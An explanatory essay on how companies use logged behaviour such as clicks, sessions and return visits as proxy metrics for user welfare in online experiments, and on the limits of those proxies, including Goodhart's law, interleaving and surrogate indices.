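# Proxy metrics and the detection of harm to users in online experiments

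## What online experiments measure and what they leave out

An online experiment, or A/B test, is a randomised trial that a website or app runs on its own users. Software assigns each user at random to either the existing version (the control) or a changed version (the treatment), then records and compares what the two groups do. Companies use these tests to decide which changes to release, such as a new ranking algorithm or a different shade of blue. The records show behaviour such as clicks, purchases, time spent and return visits, but not whether the change left users better or worse off. Companies therefore use the behaviour as a stand-in for users' welfare, and a logged quantity used this way is called a proxy metric.

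Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) open *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on online experiments, with a case from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening each ad's headline by joining it to the line of text below. The idea stayed in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer coded it and tested it on a random share of users. Within hours, an automatic alert went off because revenue looked too high to be true. The figure was correct. Revenue had risen 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing's key measures of user experience had not significantly worsened.

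### What randomisation justifies

Most tests assign whole users, not single page views, and keep each user in the same group on every visit. Both groups run at the same time, so a holiday or a news event affects them alike. For any metric, Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the treatment effect as a difference between two averages:

effect = average in the treatment group − average in the control group

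If control users average 5.00 visits in two weeks and treatment users average 4.95, the effect is −0.05 visits, or −1%. The analyst reports it with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

Without random assignment, a difference between users who get a change and users who don't would be weak evidence of the change's effect. For example, Microsoft Office 365 users who see error messages and crashes cancel their subscriptions less often than other users, because heavy users see more crashes and are also less likely to leave. Random assignment doesn't depend on how heavily someone uses the product, so it produces two groups that start out alike, on average, in usage, age, mood and every other trait, recorded or not. As long as people in one group don't affect people in the other, any later difference beyond chance comes from the change.

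In a randomised experiment, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the effect of a change on any outcome, including users' welfare. But an analyst can calculate that difference only for outcomes recorded in the log. If visits fell by 1% in a test, the analyst can conclude that the change caused fewer visits. Concluding that users are worse off also requires an assumption about what visits mean, and randomisation provides no evidence for that assumption.

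### How companies turn metrics into decisions

A single test can yield hundreds of metrics, and they often conflict. Kohavi, Tang and Xu therefore recommend that a company agree on an overall evaluation criterion, the single metric or formula it will use to decide whether an experiment succeeded, although they accept that a large organisation may have several.

Kohavi and Longbotham regard a good overall evaluation criterion, the measure used to judge an experiment, as essential. It has to respond within a week or two and still predict progress toward the company's long-term goals, which is difficult. Revenue alone is a poor criterion because a team could raise it by filling the site with ads. The number of searches is also misleading. When a search engine gets worse, people need more queries to find an answer, so the count rises even as users start to look for alternatives. Kohavi and Longbotham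 prefer sessions per user because they think people return to a search engine that works.

A guardrail metric is one that a change must not worsen, whatever else it improves. Kohavi, Tang and Xu compare it to passenger safety on a cruise ship, because better food cannot make up for a loss of safety. The nearest equivalent in software is crashes. Bing's engineers added extra links to ads and found that revenue rose while user metrics and page-loading time got worse, probably because the ads took up more room. They then showed fewer ads per query, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on the user metrics that Bing logged.

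*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a stricter guardrail at Spotify. In its example, a team wants to increase how many minutes of music people play, and uses podcast minutes as the guardrail in case the extra music only displaces podcasts. The team decides beforehand how large a fall in podcast minutes it will tolerate, and the change passes only if the data rule out a fall of that size.

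*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. According to the report, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft runs about 100,000, and Meta has spoken of hundreds of thousands. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, depending on how often people use the service. The report also cites a 2019 survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. Kohavi, Tang and Xu put the typical improvement in a key metric at 0.1% to 2%.

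### Three meanings of welfare

User welfare is how well off people are because of the service. Researchers measure at least three different things by that name, and the differences matter when someone claims that a change did no harm.

Satisfaction with a task is the narrowest of these concepts. *Behavior-based evaluation of session satisfaction* (2018), a paper on search engines, quotes a common definition of it, "the fulfillment of a specified desire or goal". Engineers usually infer satisfaction from clicks, cursor movements and the time users spend on a page after clicking a link to it.

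Economists ask instead what access to the service is worth to people. Their measure, consumer surplus, is the most a person would pay minus what the person does pay, so someone who would give $100 for a pair of shoes and pays $70 gains $30. Free services have no price to start from, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked how much money people would need to give a service up. They offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month, and carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, a drop that could easily be sampling error. The median respondent in 2017 wanted $17,530 to go a year without any search engine, but nobody had to act on that answer, and many people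 need search for their jobs.

Well-being concerns how people feel in their lives overall. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked participants how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and combined the answers into an index. They paid a random 27% of participants to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and the rest for one week. Among 19,857 Facebook users, the longer break improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread between people). Among 15,585 Instagram users, the estimate was 0.041, which missed the study's preregistered threshold after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. Psychological interventions in a meta-analysis they cite had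 an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

People can thus place a high value on a service and still feel better without it. The median Facebook user wanted roughly $40 to $50 to give it up for a month, yet people who went without it felt slightly better. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues measured both valuation and well-being in one experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Four weeks off Facebook before the 2018 US midterm election raised participants' subjective well-being and lowered the value they afterwards put on the service. The researchers suggest that the usual valuations may overstate consumer surplus. Well-being may not always be the better standard, however, because people can knowingly value something that makes them anxious, as many readers of the news do.

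A search log may record very little of this. Suppose a man wakes with a headache and searches for the symptom to find out whether he should see a doctor. If he opens one page, reads for three minutes and does not search again, engineers tend to infer that he was satisfied. The log would look the same if the page were wrong and he believed it. If he read the right answer on the results page and closed the browser, he would be satisfied, but the log would show no click. His return visits weakly indicate how much he values access, but he might return just as often to a service he would give up for ten dollars. If the page mentions brain tumours, he might open six more, read each one closely, search again at midnight and come back in the morning. His clicks, reading time and sessions would all increase even though he had a bad night.

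### Three gaps between the metric and the user

The man's bad night illustrates a construct gap, in which the logged behaviour measures something other than the welfare it stands for. *Brain Topography Adaptive Network for Satisfaction Modeling in Interactive Information Access System* (2022) describes clicks, reading time and scrolling as indirect and often incorrect evidence of satisfaction, and cites work on news recommendation in which clickbait made clicks an unreliable sign of approval. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a study of engagement with conversational AI, uses a metric that records whether a user comes back within six hours, and says of it, "The optimization target is not user welfare." A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the logged behaviour more precise.

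A time gap occurs when an effect appears after the test has ended. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that hold back low-quality posts such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most metrics and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week test would have favoured the feed with fewer of these terms. Such sign reversals, where short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, seem to be rare. Netflix researchers compared the results of 200 tests at two weeks and at two months and reached the same launch decision in 95% of them, and most of the workshop's participants did not consider reversals a common problem.

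Comparisons of early and later business metrics offer real but limited reassurance. Companies tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so the long-run record contains few of the worst changes. The comparisons also cover only business metrics, and a service can hold its users' attention for two months, or two years, without making them any happier.

The population gap concerns who is in the average. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, asks the reader to imagine a test in which half of users click under the old version and half under the new. The average effect is zero. Perhaps the change affected nobody; perhaps it stopped every clicker from clicking and won over everyone else, in which case half of all users lost out. The experiment cannot settle which, because each person sees only one version. It can only set limits. Write p₀ for the share of users with a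 good outcome under control and p₁ for the share under treatment. With no other information about the users, the fraction whom the change harms lies between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

In the clicking example, the range runs from zero to 50%. If 90% of subscribers stay under the old version and 91% stay under the new one, retention has improved, but as many as 9% of subscribers could be people who would stay under the old version and leave under the new one. Knowing more about each user narrows the range but seldom reduces it to a single value. Kallus concludes that a change with zero average effect cannot "in earnest" be considered harmless.

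Averages also dilute effects on small groups. If a change cuts a metric by 5% for one user in ten, and those users are otherwise typical, the overall average falls by 0.5%. Short tests over-represent heavy users, a problem that Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias, and people who gave up on the service last year contribute no data to this month's experiment. Randomisation makes the two groups similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of the people who have left.

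All three gaps can widen once a company rewards its teams for moving the metric. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces it to a paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 conference in Sydney. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities. A participant in the 2026 workshop gave an example from online experiments. A team finds that people who are active at day 7 tend to be active at day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at day 7 goes up, but the old correlation is no longer a reason to expect more activity at day 60.

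If a change passes a guardrail like Spotify's, the team can conclude that average podcast minutes, among people who used the app during the test, probably did not fall by more than the margin it chose. A team that only looked for a significant fall and found none can conclude less, because a test with too few users can miss a real one. Either team could then try an aggressive treatment, a stronger version of the change than the company plans to release, in the hope of making any harm large enough to detect. Whether that would work depends on why the harm went undetected. The remaining question is what a company can learn about its users' welfare from a test that shows no harm.

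## Choosing logged signals to stand for satisfaction

Most public research on what logged behaviour means comes from search engines. A person who searches usually wants something specific, so an outside judge can sometimes tell whether they found it. Other services log similar signals but often have less evidence to check them against.

### Clicks

People normally click a result after seeing only its title and a line or two of text, so a click reflects how promising the page looked, which is related to, but not the same as, how good it was.

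In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. Judges separately ranked the results by how relevant they looked. The 29 students with usable recordings in the first phase looked at the top two results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result first, so in a second phase, with 16 usable recordings, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others.

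The order of the results itself affected what students clicked. Among students who saw the swapped list, in 17 cases the judges preferred the second result and the student clicked only one of the top two. In 10 of those cases, the student clicked the first. The researchers call this trust bias. They also found a quality bias, meaning that people settle for worse results when the whole list is worse. On the judges' scale, where 1 is the most relevant, the average clicked result worsened from 2.67 to 3.27 when the list was reversed (counting only clicks in the top five positions). Clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The number of clicks therefore did reflect the worse ranking, but a click on the reversed list was also weaker evidence of a good page.

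Clicks were more informative as comparisons. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably prefer the third to the two they passed over. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges. Accuracy stayed close to 80% on the swapped and reversed lists, even though those manipulations distorted the raw clicks. Sixteen students are too few to estimate the size of either bias precisely.

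Recorded clicks can also rise when users are not clicking more. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which Microsoft added code that slightly delayed the opening of each search result. Recorded clicks went up, which made the service look more popular even though it had become slightly slower. Safari and some other browsers often cancel the message that reports a click as soon as the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. In Safari, more than half of all clicks sometimes went unrecorded. Internet Explorer did not cancel the messages, so engineers could check whether an increase came from the other browsers, in which case it was probably an artefact.

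Many teams use the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times an item appears. This rate can fall even when clicks rise, if the number of displays rises faster. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) report in *A Dirty Dozen* that Microsoft moved a block of links higher on the MSN home page and saw its click-through rate drop 40%. Clicks on the block had risen 74%, but the number of displays had tripled because far more users now reached it. The team would have misread the result without seeing the two counts separately.

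### Long stays after a click

To screen out clicks that disappointed the user, engineers often count only those followed by a long stay on the page. Someone who returns to the results after three seconds probably opened the wrong page.

Early evidence on reading time was mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite two studies in which it predicted interest or relevance, and a third, by Kelly and Belkin, in which it did not, because it varied so much between people and between tasks. For example, a reader may find what they need in a bus timetable in five seconds but spend five minutes on a badly organised page.

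*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports how often search queries failed despite a click. Trained judges at Microsoft reviewed search sessions, including screen recordings, and decided whether each query had succeeded. They marked 325 of the 5,009 queries with a click, or 6.5%, as failures. The researchers deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so the share in ordinary traffic may differ.

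### Abandonment

Engineers call a query abandoned when the user clicks nothing on the results page, and for years they generally took this as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda, in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, drew attention to the exceptions. They define a good abandonment as one in which the results page itself meets the user's need, so the user has no reason to click or refine the query. Someone who types a stock's ticker symbol may only want the price at the top of the page, whereas someone who types "facebook" almost certainly wants to visit the site.

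The problem grew as search companies put more answers on the page itself. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, note that it is worse on phones, where companies try hard to satisfy people without a click. Machmouchi (2019), in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, describes how Bing's team first treated the presence of certain elements on the page as a sign of success. Under that approach, a team could raise its score by showing more answer boxes, right or wrong. Bing's team then tried a mixture of offline and online methods, and later a measure built from the user's behaviour across the whole session.

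AI-written summaries have made missing clicks even harder to interpret. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and on 16% of visits to pages without one. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query. However, the study did not assign summaries at random or measure satisfaction. The results could mean that summaries answered people's questions, or that people accepted wrong answers and left.

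Hwang and colleagues had judges review search sessions, in which 1,008 of 1,895 abandoned queries (53.2%) had succeeded. Counting every abandonment as a failure would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right in that sample. The researchers trained a model to separate successful abandonments from failed ones, based on whether the user spent time on the results page without much scrolling and without rewording the query straight afterwards. On abandoned queries, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for the rule Microsoft had used before.

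That improvement changed how the team read at least one test. A new ranking model had raised the click metrics, but the predicted number of good abandonments fell, and the combined measure showed no significant gain. The team decided to investigate instead of releasing the model.

The judges had to infer success from a recording, whereas *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) pairs logs with ratings from the searchers themselves. Some of its data come from a live search engine, where a pop-up under the AI summary asked people to rate it from one to five. Searchers know better than judges whether they were satisfied, but the people who answer a pop-up may not resemble those who close it.

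### Second queries

People often send several queries for one need, as Radlinski and Joachims observed in *Query Chains*. When someone rewords a query, engineers call it a reformulation and usually read it as a sign that the first results were poor. Suppose a woman searches for "jaguar top speed" and then for "how fast can a jaguar run". She probably didn't find her answer. If her second query is "where do jaguars live", she may have found it and become curious. Both cases count as two queries, so a useful measure has to compare what the queries mean.

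Reformulations can still help to rank results. Someone who ignores every result for one query and then clicks a page after reformulating it has shown a preference for that page over the ignored results. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that such preferences are accurate both across chains of queries and within a single list of results.

The number of queries per session is harder to use. It falls when people find answers faster or give up, and it rises when they struggle or get interested. Kohavi and colleagues conclude that a search engine should try to reduce it only if users complete their tasks. The log doesn't directly record whether they do.

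### The Bing bug

A bug in one Bing experiment gave the treatment group very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. The two main long-term goals of Bing's executives at the time were a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. If the company had judged the experiment by short-run changes in those measures, it would have had reason to keep the bug.

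According to Kohavi and colleagues, people searched more because they couldn't find what they wanted. They clicked more ads because the ads, which the bug had not made worse, now looked more relevant next to the ordinary results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better criterion, they split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

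distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in an experiment, because the company decides how many people to put in each group. If the group sizes differ from the planned split by more than chance would explain, something has probably broken. Queries per session should go down if people are completing their tasks. The remaining measure is sessions per user. The authors, like Kohavi and Longbotham, want it to rise because they expect satisfied people to return.

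Total queries per user can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose control users average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. The treatment has a bug that drives some users away, so sessions fall to 9.9 per user, but each session now takes 2.24 queries. The total rises 11%, to about 22.2 queries per user, because the 12% rise in queries per session outweighs the 1% fall in sessions, which is the only sign that users are leaving.

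Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for sessions per user during the actual bug, so the case is strong evidence against using total queries and revenue as criteria, but much weaker evidence that sessions per user would have caught the problem. Bing later worsened its results on purpose to study such effects. Kohavi and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that a better experience eventually brings in more users, which an ordinary experiment can't test.

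### Sessions, return visits and time spent

Some evidence suggests that sessions per user responds to lasting changes in how people feel about a search engine. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bing ran a treatment for 47 days, then switched it off and kept tracking the same users. The difference in sessions per user persisted until about the third week afterwards. In another case, a bug exposed users to what the authors call a really bad experience. Three months later, the affected groups had still not fully recovered to their earlier levels, which suggests that people remember bad service, at least when it is bad enough.

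The metric can still be high for reasons other than satisfaction. A person who fails to find an answer at noon and tries again at two o'clock records two sessions. Someone whose employer has set Bing as the default may return every day whatever they think of it. Worry can also raise the count, as it did for the man with the headache.

It is also insensitive, and more time doesn't help much. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

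coefficient of variation / √(number of users)

where the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most metrics, a longer test brings in more users and the interval narrows. With sessions per user, the differences between heavy and light users also keep growing, faster than the average does. In Bing's data the two tendencies almost cancelled out, and the ratio changed by less than 10% over 31 days. A team that wants a more precise answer has to put more users into the test each day.

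This is one reason Microsoft wanted the success measure that Hwang and colleagues built. Across about 4,000 experiments, it produced a statistically significant result roughly 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. But a metric that changes more often is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers compared the two metrics in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The new measure moved in the same direction in seven, showed no significant change in four and moved in the opposite direction in one. Agreement was best for changes to ranking and presentation, and the one conflict came from a different kind of change. Hwang and colleagues accept that agreement between the two metrics does not prove that either measures satisfaction.

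Measuring return visits is similar to counting sessions per user, but simpler. A typical version records whether each person came back within a set period, such as six hours or a week. Because the result is yes or no, a few very heavy users can't dominate the average, but someone who returns once counts the same as someone who returns ten times. The measure also goes up when people come back to finish something that should have worked the first time.

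Time spent may be the signal whose meaning depends most on the service. Joachims and colleagues cite a finding by Fox and colleagues that total time on a search engine was informative about satisfaction, while Kohavi and colleagues warn that a long search session may mean frustration. On a video service, extra minutes could mean enjoyment or a habit the viewer would like to break. Time spent also need not match how much people say they value a service.

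### Known rankings on arXiv.org

All these metrics are absolute, meaning that the analyst computes a number for each version of the service and compares them across two groups of people. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008), in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, tested whether this works when it is known in advance which version is better.

They deliberately worsened the search results on arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers, in two series of steps. In the first series, they removed the extra weight that the search engine gave to matches in particular fields, such as the title, and then also shuffled the top results. In the second, they swapped two of the top five results with two from lower down, and then swapped four. Each series therefore had a known order of quality, from the original ranking through mild damage to heavy damage. The engine received roughly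 700 queries a day from about 300 internet addresses, and each series ran for about a month.

The researchers computed eight metrics for every ranking. Four measured how often people abandoned a query, how often they reworded one, how many queries they made per session and how many results they clicked per query. Two measured how high on the page the clicks fell, and two measured the time to the first and last clicks. If a worse ranking frustrates people, they should, for instance, abandon and reword more queries and click fewer results near the top.

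None of the eight signals reliably recovered the known order of quality. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, note that the signals failed even though the differences in quality were large.

Low traffic explains much of this. If a team divides a month of such traffic, about 21,000 queries, equally among six versions, each version gets 3,500 queries. If people abandon about half of their queries, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two abandonment rates is about 2.3 percentage points. The margin would be wider in practice, because queries from the same person tend to resemble each other. The test could easily miss a real increase of two points. The study therefore shows that a small service can make its search results much worse without a dependable change in its usual metrics, but not that these metrics would fail at Bing's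 scale.

### Interleaving

The same researchers also tried interleaving, a method Joachims had proposed several years earlier, in which each user sees a mixture of both rankings. Radlinski and his co-authors introduced a version that works like two captains picking teams, and Radlinski and Craswell set out the steps.

Suppose ranking A lists pages 1, 2, 3 and 4, while ranking B lists pages 2, 5, 1 and 6. The computer combines them into one list, tossing a coin each round to decide which ranking's page goes first. A wins the first toss, so the list starts with A's top page, page 1, followed by B's top page, page 2. B wins the second toss, so its next page, page 5, comes third. A's next page, page 2, is already on the list, so page 3 comes fourth. The user sees an ordinary-looking list of pages 1, 2, 5 and 3. If the user clicks pages 2 and 5, both clicks are on pages from B, so the query counts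 as one vote for B. The computer ignores ties, and the ranking with more votes over many queries wins.

Interleaving recovered the right order on arXiv.org, both in this form and in Joachims's earlier one, using the same traffic that had been too thin for the eight absolute metrics. In an ordinary A/B test, one group may happen to contain more patient people or easier questions, and the analyst needs a lot of data to average out such differences. With interleaving, the same person judges both rankings on the same query at the same moment. Trust bias matters less too, because the coin toss gives each ranking an equal chance of the top position. As in the eye-tracking study, clicks are weak evidence of how good a page is but somewhat better evidence of which of two pages someone preferred.

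Later tests found the same advantage in services with more traffic. Radlinski and Craswell compared five pairs of rankings from the normal development of a large commercial search engine. In two of the pairs, the rankings differed by less than 0.2 points out of 100 on standard quality measures calculated from expert ratings. To detect such small differences reliably, a team needed either ratings for about 5,000 queries or about 50,000 interleaved searches in which the user clicked something. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) reports ten product search experiments in which the paper's method was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests and its results correlated highly with the A/B metrics. Airbnb engineers use interleaving between offline evaluation and a full A/B test, according to *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation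 for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025).

The small differences that Radlinski and Craswell studied were ordinary product changes, and a better comparison made them visible without a stronger treatment. This is evidence that experiments on ranking changes can reveal harm without an aggressive treatment.

However, the method works only for a narrow class of changes. A company can mix two lists of results, but it can't combine a fast version of a page with a slow one, or sending a notification with not sending it. Even within search, careless mixing can break up blocks of images or news that belong together.

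Interleaving also measures only which ranking people prefer, and both may be poor. A query without a click counts for neither ranking, so if one ranking lets people read the answer on the results page, that success is missed. Analysts also can't use return visits or sessions per user to choose between the rankings, because every user has seen both. If ranking B puts alarming pages about brain tumours near the top and the man with the headache opens them, his clicks count in B's favour. To find out whether B makes people like him sleep worse or stop using the service, a company needs separate groups of users, and must then use absolute metrics with the large samples they require.

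## Checking a proxy against past experiments

An ordinary test ends too soon to show whether a change drives people away over six months. Teams therefore pick a fast metric, such as visits in the first week, and use old data to check whether it predicts the slow metric they care about. This slow metric is also called the target metric, and companies often call it their north star.

### The surrogate index

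A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome computed from several short-run metrics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out how it works. The analyst needs historical records that show both how people behaved in the short run and what happened later. The new experiment shows who got the treatment and how they behaved at first, but the later outcome is missing. The analyst fits a model to the historical records, uses it to predict the later outcome for every user in the experiment, and compares the average prediction in the two groups. With a linear model, this comes to

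predicted long-run effect = b₁ × (effect on metric 1) + b₂ × (effect on metric 2) + …

where each b is a weight from the historical records. Suppose that each extra visit in the first week goes with a 2-point higher chance of still subscribing after six months, and each failed search with a 1-point lower chance. A change that adds 0.10 visits and 0.05 failed searches per user then has a predicted effect of 0.20 − 0.05 = +0.15 percentage points.

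Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and fitted the model to three other sites. Using six quarters of data, they estimated a nine-year effect on employment close to the one measured at Riverside, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The prediction equals the true effect only under strong assumptions. Random assignment takes care of one, that the two groups start out alike. The other three concern the link between the short run and the long run:

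- There are no hidden common causes, meaning that nothing missing from the records affects both the short-run metrics and the long-run outcome.
- The whole effect of the treatment passes through the short-run metrics.
- The link carries over, so that the same early behaviour predicts the same later outcome in the new experiment as in the historical records.

Athey and colleagues express the first two as a single condition, surrogacy. Among users with the same background and short-run behaviour, knowing who got the treatment must not help predict the long-run outcome.

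A proxy that worked in past experiments can fail when a new treatment differs from the earlier ones. In one example, past advertisements were informative, so people who clicked were often interested in the product, and clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad then raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second metric would probably reduce the error but might not remove it.

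Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions, taken together, cannot be tested with only the historical records and the short experiment, so a team needs at least some experiments with long-run results. The second assumption is false for most product changes anyway because, as Sigerson and colleagues point out, a permanent change keeps affecting people after the test ends.

### Correlation across users

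Historical records show which users stayed, but not what would happen if the company changed users' behaviour. For example, people with a lot of free time watch more this week and are more likely to still be users in six months. Some of the media companies at the 2026 workshop doubted they could ever remove this kind of bias.

The bias can even reverse the sign of the predicted effect. Suppose that each extra hour of viewing tires people a little and makes them more likely to cancel, but that people with more free time watch more and are less likely to cancel. If free time has the larger influence, heavy viewers will still cancel less often than light viewers. A model fitted to those records will then predict that a change that adds an hour of viewing improves retention, when it actually reduces it. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental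 Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), it can happen even when a change affects retention only through the short-run metrics, because a hidden common cause of those metrics and retention is enough.

The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares a surrogate index with revenue measured over 18 months and reports that, after the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the treatment's effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the radio service Pandora in which many methods based on user records, including some with detailed statistical controls, gave biased estimates, occasionally with the wrong sign. They also warn that a surrogate index can look more certain than it is. Its confidence interval is narrow because the prediction leaves out most of the variation in the long-run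 outcome, and the interval does not account for hidden common causes.

### Correlation across experiments

A company with many past experiments can compare experiments instead of users. Random assignment balances free time and everything else between the groups in each experiment, on average. Each experiment can be plotted as a point, with its effect on the fast metric, such as first-week visits, on the horizontal axis and its effect on the target metric, such as retention, on the vertical axis. If the points slope upwards, changes that raised first-week visits seem to have raised retention too.

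But in any one experiment, one group will by chance contain a few more enthusiastic people, who tend to score higher on both metrics. To show the problem, Sigerson and colleagues describe taking the users from each old experiment and reshuffling them at random into two new groups, regardless of which version they saw. These placebo experiments contain no treatment effects, but their points on the chart still slope upwards, because whichever group happened to get more enthusiasts did better on both metrics.

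Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, give the size of the problem for experiments with n users split equally between two groups:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4/n) × covariance of the two metrics across users

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose a company's past changes mostly varied in how much clickbait they promoted, so clicks rose when purchases fell, and the true effects have a covariance of −1, in arbitrary units. People who click a lot also buy a lot, which adds +3 of noise. The measured covariance is therefore +2, and clicks look like a good proxy for purchases. If every experiment had been four times as large, the noise would have added only 0.75, and the measured covariance would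 have been −0.25, which has the right sign. Running more experiments of the original size would not have helped, because the noise depends on the number of users in each experiment.

Bibaut and colleagues measured the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric across 96 comparisons from Netflix. The slope was about 50% steeper when they cut each experiment down to one million users than with 15 million.

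Larger tests are therefore one remedy, though experiments compete for users. Another is to split each experiment's users into two halves at random and measure the effect on visits in one half and the effect on retention in the other. An unusually enthusiastic group in one half then doesn't affect the estimate from the other, so the two estimates no longer share noise, but each is less precise because it uses only half the users.

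A team can also estimate the noise and subtract it. The covariance of two metrics across users is easy to measure precisely, because the company can use its entire user base. At Netflix, subtraction reduced the typical bias by about 63%. But to measure that reduction, Bibaut and colleagues treated the corrected figure from the full-sized experiments as the truth, so they partly assumed that the correction works.

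Some teams evaluate launch rules directly instead of estimating the slope. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate how much the target metric would have gained under different rules. The company then adopted a new proxy, which it had computed for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

Few companies have enough suitable experiments to build an index this way. Sigerson and colleagues note that a team needs at least as many long-run experiments as there are metrics in the index, and that an index learned from tests of notifications may be very misleading for tests of ranking. The long-run record also contains few of the worst changes, so teams have less evidence of how well a proxy predicts losses than of how well it predicts gains. A team that uses the proxy to look for harm has to assume that it predicts both equally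 well.

### The short-run version of the target

The simplest proxy for a slow metric is the same metric measured early, which researchers call an autosurrogate. If the target is average daily viewing over two months, for instance, the autosurrogate is average daily viewing over two weeks.

The Netflix comparison of 200 tests, which found 95% agreement between two weeks and two months, used a version of this idea. The study, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,098 treatment groups from tests of personalisation algorithms. It used each user's first 14 days to predict that user's daily average over 63 days, then checked whether the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days.

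Always answering "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the 63-day results, so agreement of 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were significant improvements at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all such improvements. None of the changes that would have been launched was significantly negative at 63 days. That is reassuring for a company worried about harming its own metric, but the test was fairly easy because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and both figures came from the same users.

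Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests may be worth missing a third of the improvements. Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to find as many improvements as before, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks could in principle let it run four times as many experiments.

The 2026 workshop came to a similar view. Its organisers drafted propositions, which the participants discussed for eight hours and later refined. Their standard problem was to use seven days of data to predict how a change in ranking would affect daily active users six months later. Participants broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on the autosurrogate. They were sceptical of complicated indices, partly because a team soon stops trusting an index if it can't explain why the index moved. These conclusions are the judgement of people who run such systems, many of them at Netflix, Google,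 Meta and Pinterest. The public evidence that the autosurrogate is hard to improve on comes mainly from the Netflix study.

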